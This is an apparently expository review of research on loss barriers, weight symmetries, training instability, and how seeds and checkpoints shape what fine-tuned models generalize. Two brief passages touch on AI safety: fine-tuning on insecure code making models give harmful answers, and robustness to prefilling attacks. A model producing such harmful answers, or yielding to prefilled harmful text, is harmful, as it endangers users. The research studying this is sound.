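In network A, neuron 1 handles positive inputs and neuron 2 handles negative ones. In network B, these roles are swapped. On the line between A and B, both of neuron 1's weights equal c and both of neuron 2's equal −c, where c goes from 1 to −1. The output is c²x, so the mean squared error on the inputs 1 and −1 is (1 − c²)². This error is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle, which gives the same curve and the same barrier of 1 as the one-weight loss (w² − 1)², even though A and B agree on every input.

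Lubana and colleagues explain that shuffling the neurons of an untrained network and then training it in the same way produces the same trained network with its neurons shuffled. Since the starting weights are random, the shuffled start was as likely as the original. Two runs that start from different random weights will therefore almost never have their neurons in matching order, so we can infer very little about their behaviour from a barrier between them.

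In 2021 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that the order of the neurons accounts for nearly all barriers of this kind. They proposed that the neurons in most trained networks can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two of those networks. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) presents methods for finding such reorderings. A layer of 64 neurons has about 10⁸⁹ possible orders, too many to try. One of the methods instead pairs a neuron in one network with a neuron in the other if their incoming and outgoing weights are nearly the same, because the two then probably serve the same function. Finding the best pairing for a single layer is a standard problem that computers solve quickly. But the best order in one layer depends on the order in the neighbouring layers, so the method improves one layer at a time and cycles through the layers repeatedly.

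With this approach, Ainsworth and colleagues removed the barrier between image networks trained from different random weights but, according to *BUMP*, only with one type of normalisation and with networks 16 to 32 times wider than the standard version. In that paper's own experiments, large barriers remained after alignment when the networks had their standard width or twice that. Zhan, Li and Wu, in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, derived that for two-layer networks of large width m, the barrier left after the best reordering shrinks to zero at a rate of 1/√m, so quadrupling the width roughly halves it.

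Two networks are also easier to align than a whole group. B and C may each align with A but still not connect with each other. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) reports that a single reordering of one network's neurons can connect two networks at matching stages throughout their training. For groups of sufficiently wide networks, it only conjectures the strongest claim, that each network has one arrangement that connects it with all the others. The networks must meet this strongest condition to share a basin.

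### Further symmetries in transformers

Language models are transformers, whose weights can be changed in more ways without changing the output. An attention head, the part that moves information from one word to another, compares words using only the product of two weight matrices. Multiplying one matrix by any invertible matrix therefore has no effect if the other matrix is adjusted to cancel the change, much as 2 × 6 and 4 × 3 give the same result. Rotating the list of numbers that the layers pass along and add to also leaves the output unchanged, provided that all the layers' weights rotate with it.

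*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) combined these changes with reorderings of neurons and attention heads. It reports the first straight lines with little or no barrier between independently trained vision transformers and between independently trained GPT-2 language models. Reordering alone had often left barriers. Lubana and colleagues had thought symmetries other than reordering were unlikely to matter much for trained networks, and this result suggests they were wrong about transformers. It also weakens the evidence from the attempt to align the BERT models, because that attempt used only reorderings.

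Some of the success may come from loosening the requirements for alignment. Theus and colleagues got better results with soft alignments, which blend several neurons into one. Blending only approximately preserves the network's function, so the line may end at a slightly different network from the one that training produced.

In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) worked out which symmetries remain when a model uses rotary position encoding, as many current language models do. This encoding inserts a rotation between the two matrices an attention head uses to compare words, and the angle depends on how far apart the words are. With the rotation in between, fewer changes to the matrices cancel out, so the model has fewer symmetries.

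The researchers then tested how much of a transformer they could retrain from scratch and still have the resulting models connect. They reset part of a network to random weights, trained only that part with three seeds, aligned the resulting models, and measured the loss at 25 points on each line between them. The models reliably connected when only the attention layers were reset, but connected only on small datasets when the entire network was. On ImageNet and three large text collections, a barrier always remained after a full reset, even though the researchers tried many orderings of the attention heads and several seeds.

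This is hard to reconcile with the GPT-2 result of Theus and colleagues. The alignment method of Tran and colleagues appears to leave out rotations of the activations passed between layers, so it may have missed connections that a broader search would find. They warn that failing to find a connection doesn't disprove one, because nobody has a complete list of a deep model's symmetries or a way to prove that an alignment is the best possible.

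The height of a measured loss barrier depends heavily on how the networks are aligned. In small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 with a new first attention layer, matching only the order of the heads left on average 78% of the original barrier. Aligning the matrices inside each head as well reduced this to 9%. A barrier measured after a poor alignment can therefore be many times higher than the one the best alignment would leave, so the measured height is only an upper limit.

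### Runs from one pretrained checkpoint

This objection applies much less to runs fine-tuned from the same checkpoint. The argument that all orders of the neurons are equally likely applies only to random starting weights. Fine-tuning runs start from the same pretrained weights, so each neuron has the same function and position in every run at the start. Fine-tuning rarely moves the weights far enough to make two runs reordered copies of each other, because at least one run would have to undo much of what pretraining built and rebuild it in a different order.

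Identical starting weights do not guarantee a straight line without a barrier, since most of the image networks that Frankle and colleagues tested also needed some shared training. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* describes shared early training and alignment as the two situations in which such lines usually occur. The objection can also apply again to any new layers that developers add before fine-tuning, if those layers contain hidden neurons.

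A barrier between two fine-tuned versions of the same model is therefore better evidence of a real difference than a barrier between two models trained from scratch. It doesn't prove that their behaviour differs, because two runs could change the pretrained weights in incompatible ways and still produce nearly the same outputs.

### Connected models that disagree

The absence of a barrier is weak evidence that two models behave alike, partly because the loss is an average over many inputs. Suppose two models each get 50 of 1,000 test items wrong, with no errors in common, so they disagree on 100 items. If the first model's errors disappear at the same rate as the second's appear along the line between the models, the total stays at 50 and the error rate has no barrier.

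A short step along the line between two networks can change many more answers than the change in accuracy suggests. *BUMP* took pairs of aligned image networks, 16 times the standard width, and moved one network in each pair a tenth of the way towards the other. On average, this changed about 120 of 10,000 predictions. About 60 of the changes turned a wrong answer into a right one, about 40 did the opposite, and most of the rest replaced one wrong answer with another. Accuracy therefore rose by only about 0.2 percentage points.

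A loss barrier depends on the data used to measure the loss, so two models can follow different rules and still have no barrier between them on the training data. For example, suppose a model with two inputs outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in the training data the two inputs are always equal and the right answer is their common value. Model A has weights (1, 0) and uses only the first input, while model B has weights (0, 1) and uses only the second. Every weighted average of their weights gives the right answer on all the training data, so the loss is zero along the whole line between them. But on a test item with inputs 1 and 0, A outputs 1 and B outputs 0.

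Measuring the barrier on items that separate the two rules doesn't help either. If the right answer for one such item is 1, the squared error is 0 for A, 1 for B and 0.25 for their average. The mean of the two models' errors is 0.5, so the loss at the midpoint lies below it and there is still no barrier. The difference shows in the losses of A and B themselves, so anyone with a diagnostic set of such items can test both models on it without interpolating.

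Lubana and colleagues accept that models with different mechanisms can be linearly connected, and give a linear system like this one as an example. They add in the conclusion of *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* that, in their simplified setting, such a connection requires the two mechanisms to be of similar complexity. The position of a box and the shape of an animal differ greatly in complexity, which would explain why that experiment produced barriers so readily. Two rules of similar complexity might produce no barrier. The dispositions a developer cares about, such as flattering users or being frank with them, may not always differ in complexity as much as the box and the animal do.

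### Curved paths

In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues found ways to construct curved paths of low loss around the barriers between independently trained image networks. The method of Draxler and colleagues starts with the straight line, places points along it and moves them towards lower loss, so that the line gradually bends around the barrier. A simple version of the other approach uses one additional set of weights, θ_M, to bend the path:

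θ(t) = (1 − t)²·θ_A + 2t(1 − t)·θ_M + t²·θ_B, with t between 0 and 1.

The curve starts at model A (t = 0) and ends at model B (t = 1). Ordinary training at randomly chosen points on the curve adjusts θ_M until the loss is low along the whole curve.

The two-neuron network shows why there is so often a path around a barrier. If we add a third neuron with incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 0, the output doesn't change. Starting from network A, we can gradually raise the third neuron's outgoing weight while lowering that of neuron 1, until the third neuron has replaced neuron 1. Neuron 1 then has outgoing weight 0, so we can change its incoming weight from 1 to −1 without affecting the output, and then use it to replace neuron 2 in the same way. Neuron 2's incoming weight can then change from −1 to 1, and neuron 2 can replace the third neuron. This gives network B, and the output stays correct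 at every step, even though the straight line from A to B still has a barrier of 1.

Lubana and colleagues build on earlier theorems to show that, under certain assumptions, such a path must exist if each layer has one more neuron than a perfect fit needs, even between models with different mechanisms. They also found curved paths between their networks trained with boxes and those trained without. These paths were good only on the kind of data used to find them, and accuracy on the other versions of the images changed along the way. The models on the path had to change from one mechanism to the other at some point, but the training data did not determine where.

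The evidence for curved paths comes mainly from image classifiers. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* extends it to one pair of image generators and one pair of models that match images with captions. For both pairs, the usual training method failed to keep the loss low along the path, and the researchers had to use a different one.

Basins are therefore separate only along straight lines. Training doesn't follow straight lines, so a barrier doesn't show that a run can't move from one basin to another. The BERT runs may have stayed in their clusters because nothing in the data pushed them out, even if there was an easy path around the barrier.

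### Peaks along the path

The peak in BUMP ("Brief Unexpected Mid-Interpolation Peak") is a small rise in accuracy near the ends of the line. When the researchers moved an aligned network 5% to 10% of the way towards its partner, test accuracy rose by 0.05 points on average for networks 4 times the standard width and by 0.18 points at 16 times. Accuracy then fell towards the middle, and despite the name, a rise in loss around the midpoint is still an ordinary barrier.

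The researchers tested whether a model one tenth of the way from A to B follows A's rule with a little of B's mixed in, by looking at the answers that improved after this small step. The new answer was B's first choice in about 41 cases per pair of networks, but it was also the first choice of an unrelated third network in about 39. The blended model had therefore taken over hardly any answers from B in particular. The direction of the step still mattered, because a step of the same relative size towards random weights brought no gain. All these networks were image classifiers trained from scratch, and fine-tuned language models may behave differently.

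### Conclusions from a measured barrier

A loss barrier shows for certain only that some mixtures of the two models' weights do worse on the measured data than the models' own losses would suggest. A developer who wants to merge models needs to know this. What a barrier implies about behaviour depends on where the models come from. If an old model and its successor were pretrained separately, the developer should expect a barrier even if the two behave identically, so it is almost no evidence about behaviour until someone has aligned their weights well. If both come from one checkpoint, a barrier is a good reason to look for a difference in behaviour.

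How strongly a barrier suggests drift depends on the training recipe, as the comparison of BERT sizes showed. A developer can find out by retraining with the old recipe several times and checking whether barriers appear between runs that no diagnostic test can distinguish. If they do, a barrier between the old model and the new one is not evidence of drift.

Even when a barrier reflects a change of mechanism, it does not show what changed. Lubana and colleagues met this problem when they used their claim to design a fine-tuning method that removes a network's dependence on a misleading cue. The method adds two terms to the loss. One creates a barrier between the new weights and the old ones, and the other makes the network's internal activity similar on images with and without the cue, which here was a box. Ordinary fine-tuning with small steps on 2,500 images without boxes had little effect.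 A network that had seen boxes on 60% of its training images still followed the box 90% of the time when it conflicted with the photograph. With the new method, this fell to 9%, about chance level.

They then left out the term that compares internal activity and kept only the one that creates a barrier. This worked almost as well on the boxes. On another dataset, where the cue was a picture of clothing attached to each photograph, some networks learned to avoid the class that the cue indicated. One set of networks scored 71% without the cue and only 20% with the correct cue, so the clothing still determined many of their answers.

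## What decides which cluster a run joins

The 100 BERT runs all started from the same pretrained weights, so only the fine-tuning seed, which sets the random choices made during fine-tuning, can have put 12 of them in the smaller cluster. A model's full training has two other sources of variation. The pretraining seed sets the initial random weights and the order of the pretraining text. The choice of checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during pretraining, determines where fine-tuning starts. Because a recipe includes the starting weights, two models that differ in pretraining seed or checkpoint come from different fine-tuning recipes, even if the rest of their fine-tuning is identical.

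### Perturbing one copy of a network

In the experiment by Frankle and colleagues, the two copies of a network differed at every step after the split, so it could not show how small a difference is enough to cause a barrier. Kwok and colleagues replaced all of these differences with a single change:

1. Choose the starting weights, either random or from a pretrained model.
2. Train the network for t steps.
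3. Make two copies and add a small perturbation to the weights of one.
4. Train both copies to the end on the same examples in the same order, with the same image alterations and exactly reproducible hardware calculations.
5. Measure the loss barrier between the finished networks at 11 evenly spaced points on the line, using the training data.

Without a perturbation, the two copies ended up identical, so any barrier must come from the perturbation. The researchers moved the weights either in the direction of an extra training step on a few randomly chosen examples or in a random direction. They expressed the size of both perturbations relative to the random weights that a new network starts with.

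Ordinary retraining disturbs a run at every step, so this procedure gives a lower limit on how unstable ordinary training is. Kwok and colleagues confirmed this by repeating the older experiment, which produced barriers at least as high.

### The first half per cent of training

For a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 from random weights, a perturbation of 0.01% at the start led to a large barrier. Changing a single weight out of roughly a million was still enough. That change is much smaller than the differences that arise when GPUs do their calculations in a varying order, so two runs of this network with the same seed on ordinary hardware may end in different basins.

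This sensitivity fades quickly. The same perturbations produced much smaller barriers when applied at about step 125, 0.5% of the way through the 25,000 training steps. From the halfway point, only a perturbation of 10% produced any barrier. Frankle's copies needed a longer shared start (3%), but their training also introduced new random differences at every later step.

The one-weight loss (w² − 1)² illustrates why timing matters. Gradient descent, the basic training method, adds −η·4w(w² − 1) to w at each step, where η sets the step size. Near w = 0 this is about 4ηw, so each step multiplies w by about 1 + 4η. A run that starts at 0.0001 ends at 1, while one that starts at −0.0001 ends at −1. A change of 0.0002 at the start is therefore enough to switch the outcome, but once w has reached 0.5, switching it takes a push of more than 0.5 in the negative direction.

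In the toy example, the gap between two runs grows exponentially at first. Kwok and colleagues looked for exponential growth in their networks but found none, either in the distance between the weights or in the barrier, so the cause of the early sensitivity is still unclear. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cautions that it is only an analogy to say that starting weights select a basin, because noisy and changing step sizes make training much more complicated than simple descent.

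Reordering the neurons did not lower the barriers at all. Kwok and colleagues take this as a sign that the two copies compute different things, since the same method does remove part of the barrier between networks trained from different random weights. They concede that a better method might succeed. Theirs tries only reorderings, and it left every neuron in place in the transformers they fine-tuned. Newer methods, such as the one in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026), also cover the other symmetries of transformers. Pairs with higher barriers also had less similar internal activity in their last layers, which is better evidence that the copies compute different things.

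Training settings changed the odds of a barrier but did not remove the early sensitivity. Training was more stable with a warm-up (the period when the step size rises slowly to its full value) ten times as long, and with a wider network with fewer layers. Combining the two helped further, but perturbations at the start still produced barriers. Adam, the optimiser that developers commonly use for language models, made training less stable than plain gradient descent. The paper's main text and appendix disagree about two other settings. The main text says that larger batches increase stability and weight decay reduces it, while the appendix says the opposite of both.

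None of these experiments used a diagnostic set. They show when a small change can send a network to a different basin, but not which rule it then follows or whether many such runs would fall into a few clusters.

### Fine-tuning from a pretrained model

Pretrained networks tolerate far larger perturbations. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, photographs in 100 classes, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Perturbations of up to 1%, even at the start of fine-tuning, produced a barrier of 0.00 to two decimal places. When they pretrained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the barrier was at most 0.01. When fine-tuning started from a checkpoint taken 0.24% of the way through pretraining, the barriers were closer to those of training from scratch.

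The two copies still ended up 38 to 40 units apart in weight space after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 from the last of these checkpoints, and the distance was almost the same for a perturbation of 0.001% as for one of 1%. Pretraining had put both copies in a region where such differences no longer created a barrier, but it had not made the final weights predictable.

Other work suggests that even larger changes to fine-tuning can leave two models connected. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on three tiny training sets, each selected by a different seed, and found low loss along the lines between the resulting models. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) trained a language model further with two methods, evolution strategies and a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. Accuracy did not drop significantly along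 the line between the two resulting models, but the test covered only three intermediate points and measured accuracy instead of loss.

The BERT clusters are an exception to this stability, and Kwok and colleagues found others. They fine-tuned models from MultiBERT, a set of BERT models pretrained with different seeds, on five language tasks. BERT was more sensitive to the size of the perturbation than the image networks were. Perturbations early in fine-tuning consistently led to larger barriers than later ones. This suggests that much of the separation happened before Juneja and colleagues first saved their models.

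### When more pretraining reduces stability

The image networks were more stable after longer pretraining, but MultiBERT was not on every task. Kwok and colleagues compared its checkpoints from 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 steps of pretraining. The last checkpoint had the largest barriers on two of the five tasks, QNLI (deciding whether a sentence answers a question) and RTE (a small set of inference problems).

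The same tendency appeared in OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. Fine-tuning it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, led to higher barriers when the runs started from later checkpoints. The checkpoints were taken after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). An image transformer that received additional training on ImageNet before fine-tuning had barriers about ten times as high as the version without it. The fine-tuning results average only two runs per setting, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

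Kwok and colleagues offer a possible explanation, citing *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), which reports that longer pretraining sometimes leads to worse models after fine-tuning. They suspect that the last MultiBERT checkpoint has overfitted to its pretraining data, and note that it was less accurate on the tasks before fine-tuning than earlier checkpoints. On QNLI, it scored 0.44, against 0.52 and 0.54, but QNLI has two possible answers, so all three scores are close to chance. After fine-tuning, the last checkpoint had the highest accuracy on all five tasks, including 0.91 on QNLI against 0.89 and 0.84. At least for MultiBERT, then, the less stable starting point also produced more accurate models, and a developer would probably choose it.

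The distance between two models' weights is not a reliable measure of the barrier between them. Distance and barrier rose together closely in the small image networks but had little or no correlation in the fine-tuned BERT models. The main text suggests that the relationship may hold only for smaller models, but the appendix reports a clearer correlation for OLMo, which is much larger than BERT. Distance may still help predict behaviour even when it is a poor predictor of barriers, since it predicted the HANS scores of the 100 BERT runs fairly well.

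### The same fine-tuning from neighbouring checkpoints

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested behaviour directly to see how the choice of checkpoint affects what a model learns from fine-tuning, an effect that barriers do not reveal. They used the published checkpoints of two families of language models, OLMo3 (7 and 32 billion weights) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion), and built test items on which a shallow pattern and the real task give different answers.

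In one test, the prompt contains solved sums whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on. To get the next sum right, a model has to calculate it instead of continuing the pattern. OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its accuracy on ten ordinary datasets stayed stable throughout pretraining, so those scores gave no reason to prefer any one of the three checkpoints.

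The effect of fine-tuning also depended on the starting checkpoint. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo3 checkpoints on insecure computer code, which can make a model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The fine-tuning made harmful answers more likely for some checkpoints and slightly less likely for others, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly during pretraining. They found similar jumps when they trained models on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function and asked the models to describe the function.

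They then picked two OLMo3-32B checkpoints, one with consistently high scores on their tests (after 4.5 trillion tokens) and one with low scores (after 4.9 trillion), and gave both the same further training:

| Further training | Test | 4.5 trillion tokens | 4.9 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GPQA, difficult science questions | 36.3% | 29.8% |
| General, including 1,000 safety examples | Robustness to prefilling attacks | 53% | 21% |

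In a prefilling attack, someone writes the first words of a harmful answer and has the model continue. The 4.5-trillion checkpoint also did better than the final one, which developers would normally use. Since the researchers chose the pair for its contrast, the typical difference between two checkpoints is probably smaller. They did not separate the effect of the checkpoint from that of the fine-tuning seed, so some of the gap could be ordinary variation between runs.

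Wen and colleagues rule out some simpler explanations. One extra pretraining step barely changed a checkpoint's answers, even with a large step size, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the jumps without removing them. The one-step result is consistent with the butterfly effect, since altering one weight made a difference that appeared only after thousands of further steps. Wen and colleagues think that general and shallow ways of solving a task compete for limited space in the network, and that the recent pretraining data determines which wins.

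How well a checkpoint does depends on the data used to test it. In one test, the prompt swaps the labels for positive and negative reviews, and the model has to follow the new labels. Across checkpoints, the correlation between success on two collections of film reviews was only 0.43, and the correlation between success on reviews and on topic classification was near zero. A developer who picks a checkpoint because it does well on one diagnostic set may be picking one that does poorly on another.

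### The pretraining seed

To study the effect of the pretraining seed, researchers must repeat pretraining many times, which is feasible only with small models. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in their random starting weights and data order. The training text consisted of statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. It identified the cities only by code numbers and never gave their coordinates, so a model had to infer the map from the statements.

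In the new fine-tuning task, the model was given four cities and had to output the angle between the line joining the first two and the line joining the last two. The cities in each training example came either all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world. The out-of-distribution test examples mixed the two groups, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees.

The final pretraining losses were all within 5% of each other, but accuracy on the mixed groups ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Always giving the most common angle would score 0.10. Models that had never seen a statement linking the two groups reached at most 0.20, so Yang and Park count only scores above 0.205 as generalization. By this standard, 216 of the 278 runs failed. Only 15 scored 0.30 or more, which means that a developer would need about 13 pretraining runs for an even chance of getting one of them.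 (The paper sorts the runs into four tiers, but the researchers chose the dividing lines themselves, so the tiers are not evidence of clusters.)

Pretraining loss and in-distribution accuracy were of little help in finding the runs that generalized best. Only two of the 27 runs with the lowest pretraining loss were among the best 15, about as many as expected by chance. After fine-tuning, most runs had high in-distribution accuracy (median 0.89), whether or not they generalized.

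To compare the effect of the fine-tuning seed, Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 of the pretrained models, chosen at random, with ten data orders each. The pretraining seed accounted for 73.6% of the variance in the score. In a second set of seven models, chosen to include both good and bad ones, it accounted for 89.9%, but a sample with more extreme models inflates this figure. The fine-tuning seed mattered most for models near the dividing line between good and bad. One of these scored from 0.09 to 0.31 depending on the seed, while two bad models never exceeded 0.10 in 28 fine-tuning runs.

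These percentages do not apply to the BERT runs, because those runs all shared one pretrained model and the fine-tuning seed also set the head's starting values. BERT on MNLI may resemble the models near the dividing line, whose pretraining did not determine which cluster a run would join.

The paper also suggests that the outcome is mostly settled before pretraining ends. Yang and Park fine-tuned each of 266 runs from the point where it first reached a fixed loss, which happened between 230,000 and 656,000 steps. The scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those from the end of pretraining, so further training changed the ranking little. The small models were much steadier than OLMo3 with its jumps, perhaps because they trained on far simpler data.

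Neither the starting weights nor the data order made a run good by itself. The researchers took ten seeds, combined the starting weights from each with the data order from every other, and pretrained all 90 new combinations. The original run's performance did not predict how well its starting weights did with other data orders (correlation of −0.12) or how well its data order did with other starting weights (0.02). A developer therefore can't count on starting weights that did well once to do well again after the data changes.

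### Copying a good representation

Yang and Park attribute the differences to the representation a model forms in pretraining, meaning the pattern of internal activity that stands for each city. In a separate version of the experiment, they fed each city's true coordinates into the network throughout training, and accuracy on the mixed groups rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they assigned the coordinates to the wrong cities, accuracy stayed at 0.17, so the improvement came from the correct locations rather than the extra input.

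A developer seldom knows the right representation, but may have another model that contains a better one. Representation distillation copies it by adding a penalty to the training loss:

‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)‖²

Here h₅ is the activity after the fifth of the six layers on text x, θ the weights of the model in training, and θ_teacher the fixed weights of the better model. The penalty is zero when the two models have the same activity. The researchers first trained the weaker model on ordinary pretraining text with this penalty, then fine-tuned it on the angle task with the penalty still on. The scores of two bad models rose to 0.28 and 0.27. Both stages were necessary. Without the first stage, the score was at most 0.10. Without the penalty in the second stage, one model reached 0.20 and fell back to 0.13.

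Yang and Park trained the same two models to reproduce the better model's next-character predictions. Their predictions then matched its predictions more often, but their accuracy on the mixed groups stayed at 0.07. If the same holds for larger models, a developer could train a successor to match its predecessor's answers closely and still find that the two generalize differently after the next round of fine-tuning.

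The researchers repeated the experiment with Pythia, a family of public language models, using two model sizes with ten pretraining seeds each. They fine-tuned the models on invented facts about where people live and which country each city is in. They then asked which country some of these people live in, choosing people for whom the models had seen only the separate facts.

| Pythia model | Plain fine-tuning | Penalty towards its own original activity | Penalty towards a better model's activity |
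|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million weights, weakest seed | 0.222 | 0.256 | 0.403 |
| 410 million weights, first weak seed | 0.278 | 0.34 to 0.42 | 0.47 to 0.56 |
| 410 million weights, second weak seed | 0.370 | 0.31 to 0.37 | 0.48 to 0.55 |

The figures with a penalty are for deep layers only. At shallow layers, copying the better model's activity added nothing to the effect of the penalty itself. Yang and Park chose the better models, which served as teachers, by their scores when each was fine-tuned with a penalty towards its own activity. With plain fine-tuning, one of the two larger teachers scored only 0.30.

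That penalty on its own can serve as a test of the starting point. Under plain fine-tuning, the bad models in the city experiment fitted the training task by reshaping their representations. When the penalty held the representations in place, many of them could no longer learn that task. In-distribution accuracy then ranged from 0.10 to 0.86, and a cut-off at 0.70 separated the models that generalized from the others quite well. The test needs no out-of-distribution data, but nobody has shown that it works at the scale of current models.

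### The cost of another sample

The fine-tuning seed is the source of randomness that takes the least compute to resample, because the developer keeps the pretrained weights and repeats only the fine-tuning. Even this can take too much compute, as it did for Kirouane and Petrocheilos.

If the developer saved several checkpoints during pretraining, trying another one takes about as much compute, since it requires one more round of fine-tuning. The checkpoints come from the same pretraining run, so they share its starting weights and most of its history. Comparing them can show whether the result depends on when pretraining stopped, but not what another pretraining seed would have produced.

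Resampling the pretraining seed requires repeating pretraining. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used about 1.07 trillion tokens for its pretraining experiments with 3-billion-weight models, which ruled out repeating every configuration. It added two seeds for the configuration that mattered most to its conclusions. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion weights, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly between seeds, even when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights differed. These models are small by current standards, and a developer of a leading model will usually have a single pretraining run.

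A noise floor measured by repeating only the fine-tuning leaves out variation between pretraining runs. In the random sample of 43 city models, the standard deviation was 0.021 between fine-tuning seeds and 0.036 between pretraining seeds, which combine to about 0.042 (the square root of 0.021² + 0.036²). In this example, a noise floor based only on fine-tuning seeds would be half as large as it should be for comparing an old model with a successor pretrained from scratch. It would be the right size if both models came from the same checkpoint.

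## When outcomes across runs form separate groups and when they vary smoothly

A standard deviation describes the variation between runs well if their scores scatter around one centre, but it hides separate groups. A histogram of scores from many runs can reveal these groups by showing how many runs fall into each range. A distribution with more than one peak is called multimodal, or bimodal if it has exactly two. The groups are clusters in behaviour, and finding them does not require comparing weights.

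### Two rules for forming a question

To turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question, an English speaker moves "does" to the front. Two rules give this result: the linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as "does"), and the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. They differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The hierarchical rule gives the correct "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", and the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

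Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on this task from random weights, with 80 seeds for each recipe. All the training questions fitted both rules. The data also included statements that the model only had to repeat. Some had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing", and training on such statements encourages a model to learn sentence structure. The diagnostic set contained only sentences on which the rules differ, so a model that always follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% and one that always follows the linear rule scores 0%.

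When 90% of the repeated statements favoured the hierarchical rule, most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. The scores of three-layer models had a single peak around 70%, and few reached 100%. Zhao and colleagues think the smaller models lack the capacity to apply either rule consistently.

The mean can be misleading in such a case. Suppose 56 of the 80 six-layer models scored 100% and the other 24 scored 0%. Their mean would be 70%, the same as a typical three-layer model's score, although no six-layer model scored near it. A developer who looked only at the two means would conclude that the extra layers had made no difference. The standard deviation would be 46 points, so one standard deviation above the mean would be 116%, which is impossible.

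Changing the training data mainly changed the probability that a run lands in each cluster. When only 10% of the repeated statements favoured the hierarchical rule, some runs still scored between 80% and 100%, while others scored 0%. Even when all the repeated statements favoured the hierarchical rule, some runs learned the linear rule.

### Skills that appear at a certain size

Some capabilities seem to appear suddenly when developers train a larger model. Zhao and colleagues argue that such a jump can come from a gradual change in the share of runs that learn the skill. They trained transformers of many sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 seeds per size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a low-scoring group and a high-scoring group. As size increased, the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs both rose gradually.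 The one exception was the step from two layers to three, where a successful group appeared abruptly.

The most common score jumped as soon as the successful group became the larger one. A developer who trains one model per size may see a jump at almost any size. If 40% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next, a single run at each size will show a failure followed by a success 36% of the time, and a success followed by a failure 16% of the time, as if the larger model had lost the skill.

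In a second task, models counted from one number to another, with 250 seeds per model size. As the networks became wider, mean accuracy fell and then recovered. The mean among runs with at least 50% accuracy rose throughout, so the dip came entirely from a lower probability of reaching 50%.

To study a real language model without repeating its pretraining, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a public model with half a billion weights, and replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights. They then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. They repeated this with 80 random replacements per mixture:

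| MMLU questions in the training mixture | Accuracy of the 80 runs on MMLU |
|---|---|
| 5% | nearly all close to 0% |
| 10% | one group close to 0%, another at 25% or more |
| more than 20% | all around 25% or more |

Runs close to 0% did worse than guessing because they failed to give an answer in the required format. The two groups at 10% therefore differ mainly in whether the model learned the format, and much less in what it knows. A version with 1.5 billion weights did not split at the 10% mixture. (The paper's main text gives 80 runs for this larger model and its appendix gives 20.)

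This experiment is the closest of these to current practice, but developers do not normally destroy the last layers of a model before training it further. It shows that training runs from a pretrained language model can split into groups on a standard benchmark, but not how often this happens in ordinary fine-tuning.

### The dip test

A histogram of few runs can have two peaks by chance, and its shape also depends on how wide one makes the bars. The usual check is the dip test, which Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, introduced. It measures how far a sample is from the nearest distribution with a single peak:

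1. For every score x, compute the proportion of runs that scored x or less. As x increases, this curve climbs from 0 to 1. It is steep where many runs lie close together and flat across a gap.
2. Consider the same curve for distributions with one peak. Each of these gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it, so none can be steep, then flat, then steep again.
3. Find the single-peaked curve that stays closest to the curve of the runs. The largest vertical distance between the two is the dip.

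If half the runs score 0% and half score 100%, the dip is 0.25, the highest possible value. For any two tight groups, the dip is half the proportion of runs in the smaller group, so if that group has 12 runs out of 100, the dip is 0.06.

Runs from a single-peaked distribution also have some dip by chance. The p-value is the probability of getting a dip at least as large as the observed one from such a distribution. Of the many single-peaked distributions, the test uses the uniform, in which all scores within a range are equally likely. This is a borderline case, because the slightest hollow in the middle would create two peaks. *Comments on the Unadjusted Dip Test Quantile Table* describes a table of typical dips based on 1,000,001 simulated uniform samples for each sample size. It adds that the uniform is the hardest single-peaked distribution to rule out only for large samples, and that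 even this rests on a conjecture, though a very plausible one. The standard software, documented in CRAN's *Package {diptest}*, looks up the p-value in this table or simulates new samples.

A low p-value is evidence of more than one peak, but it doesn't show how many peaks there are or which group a run near the boundary belongs to.

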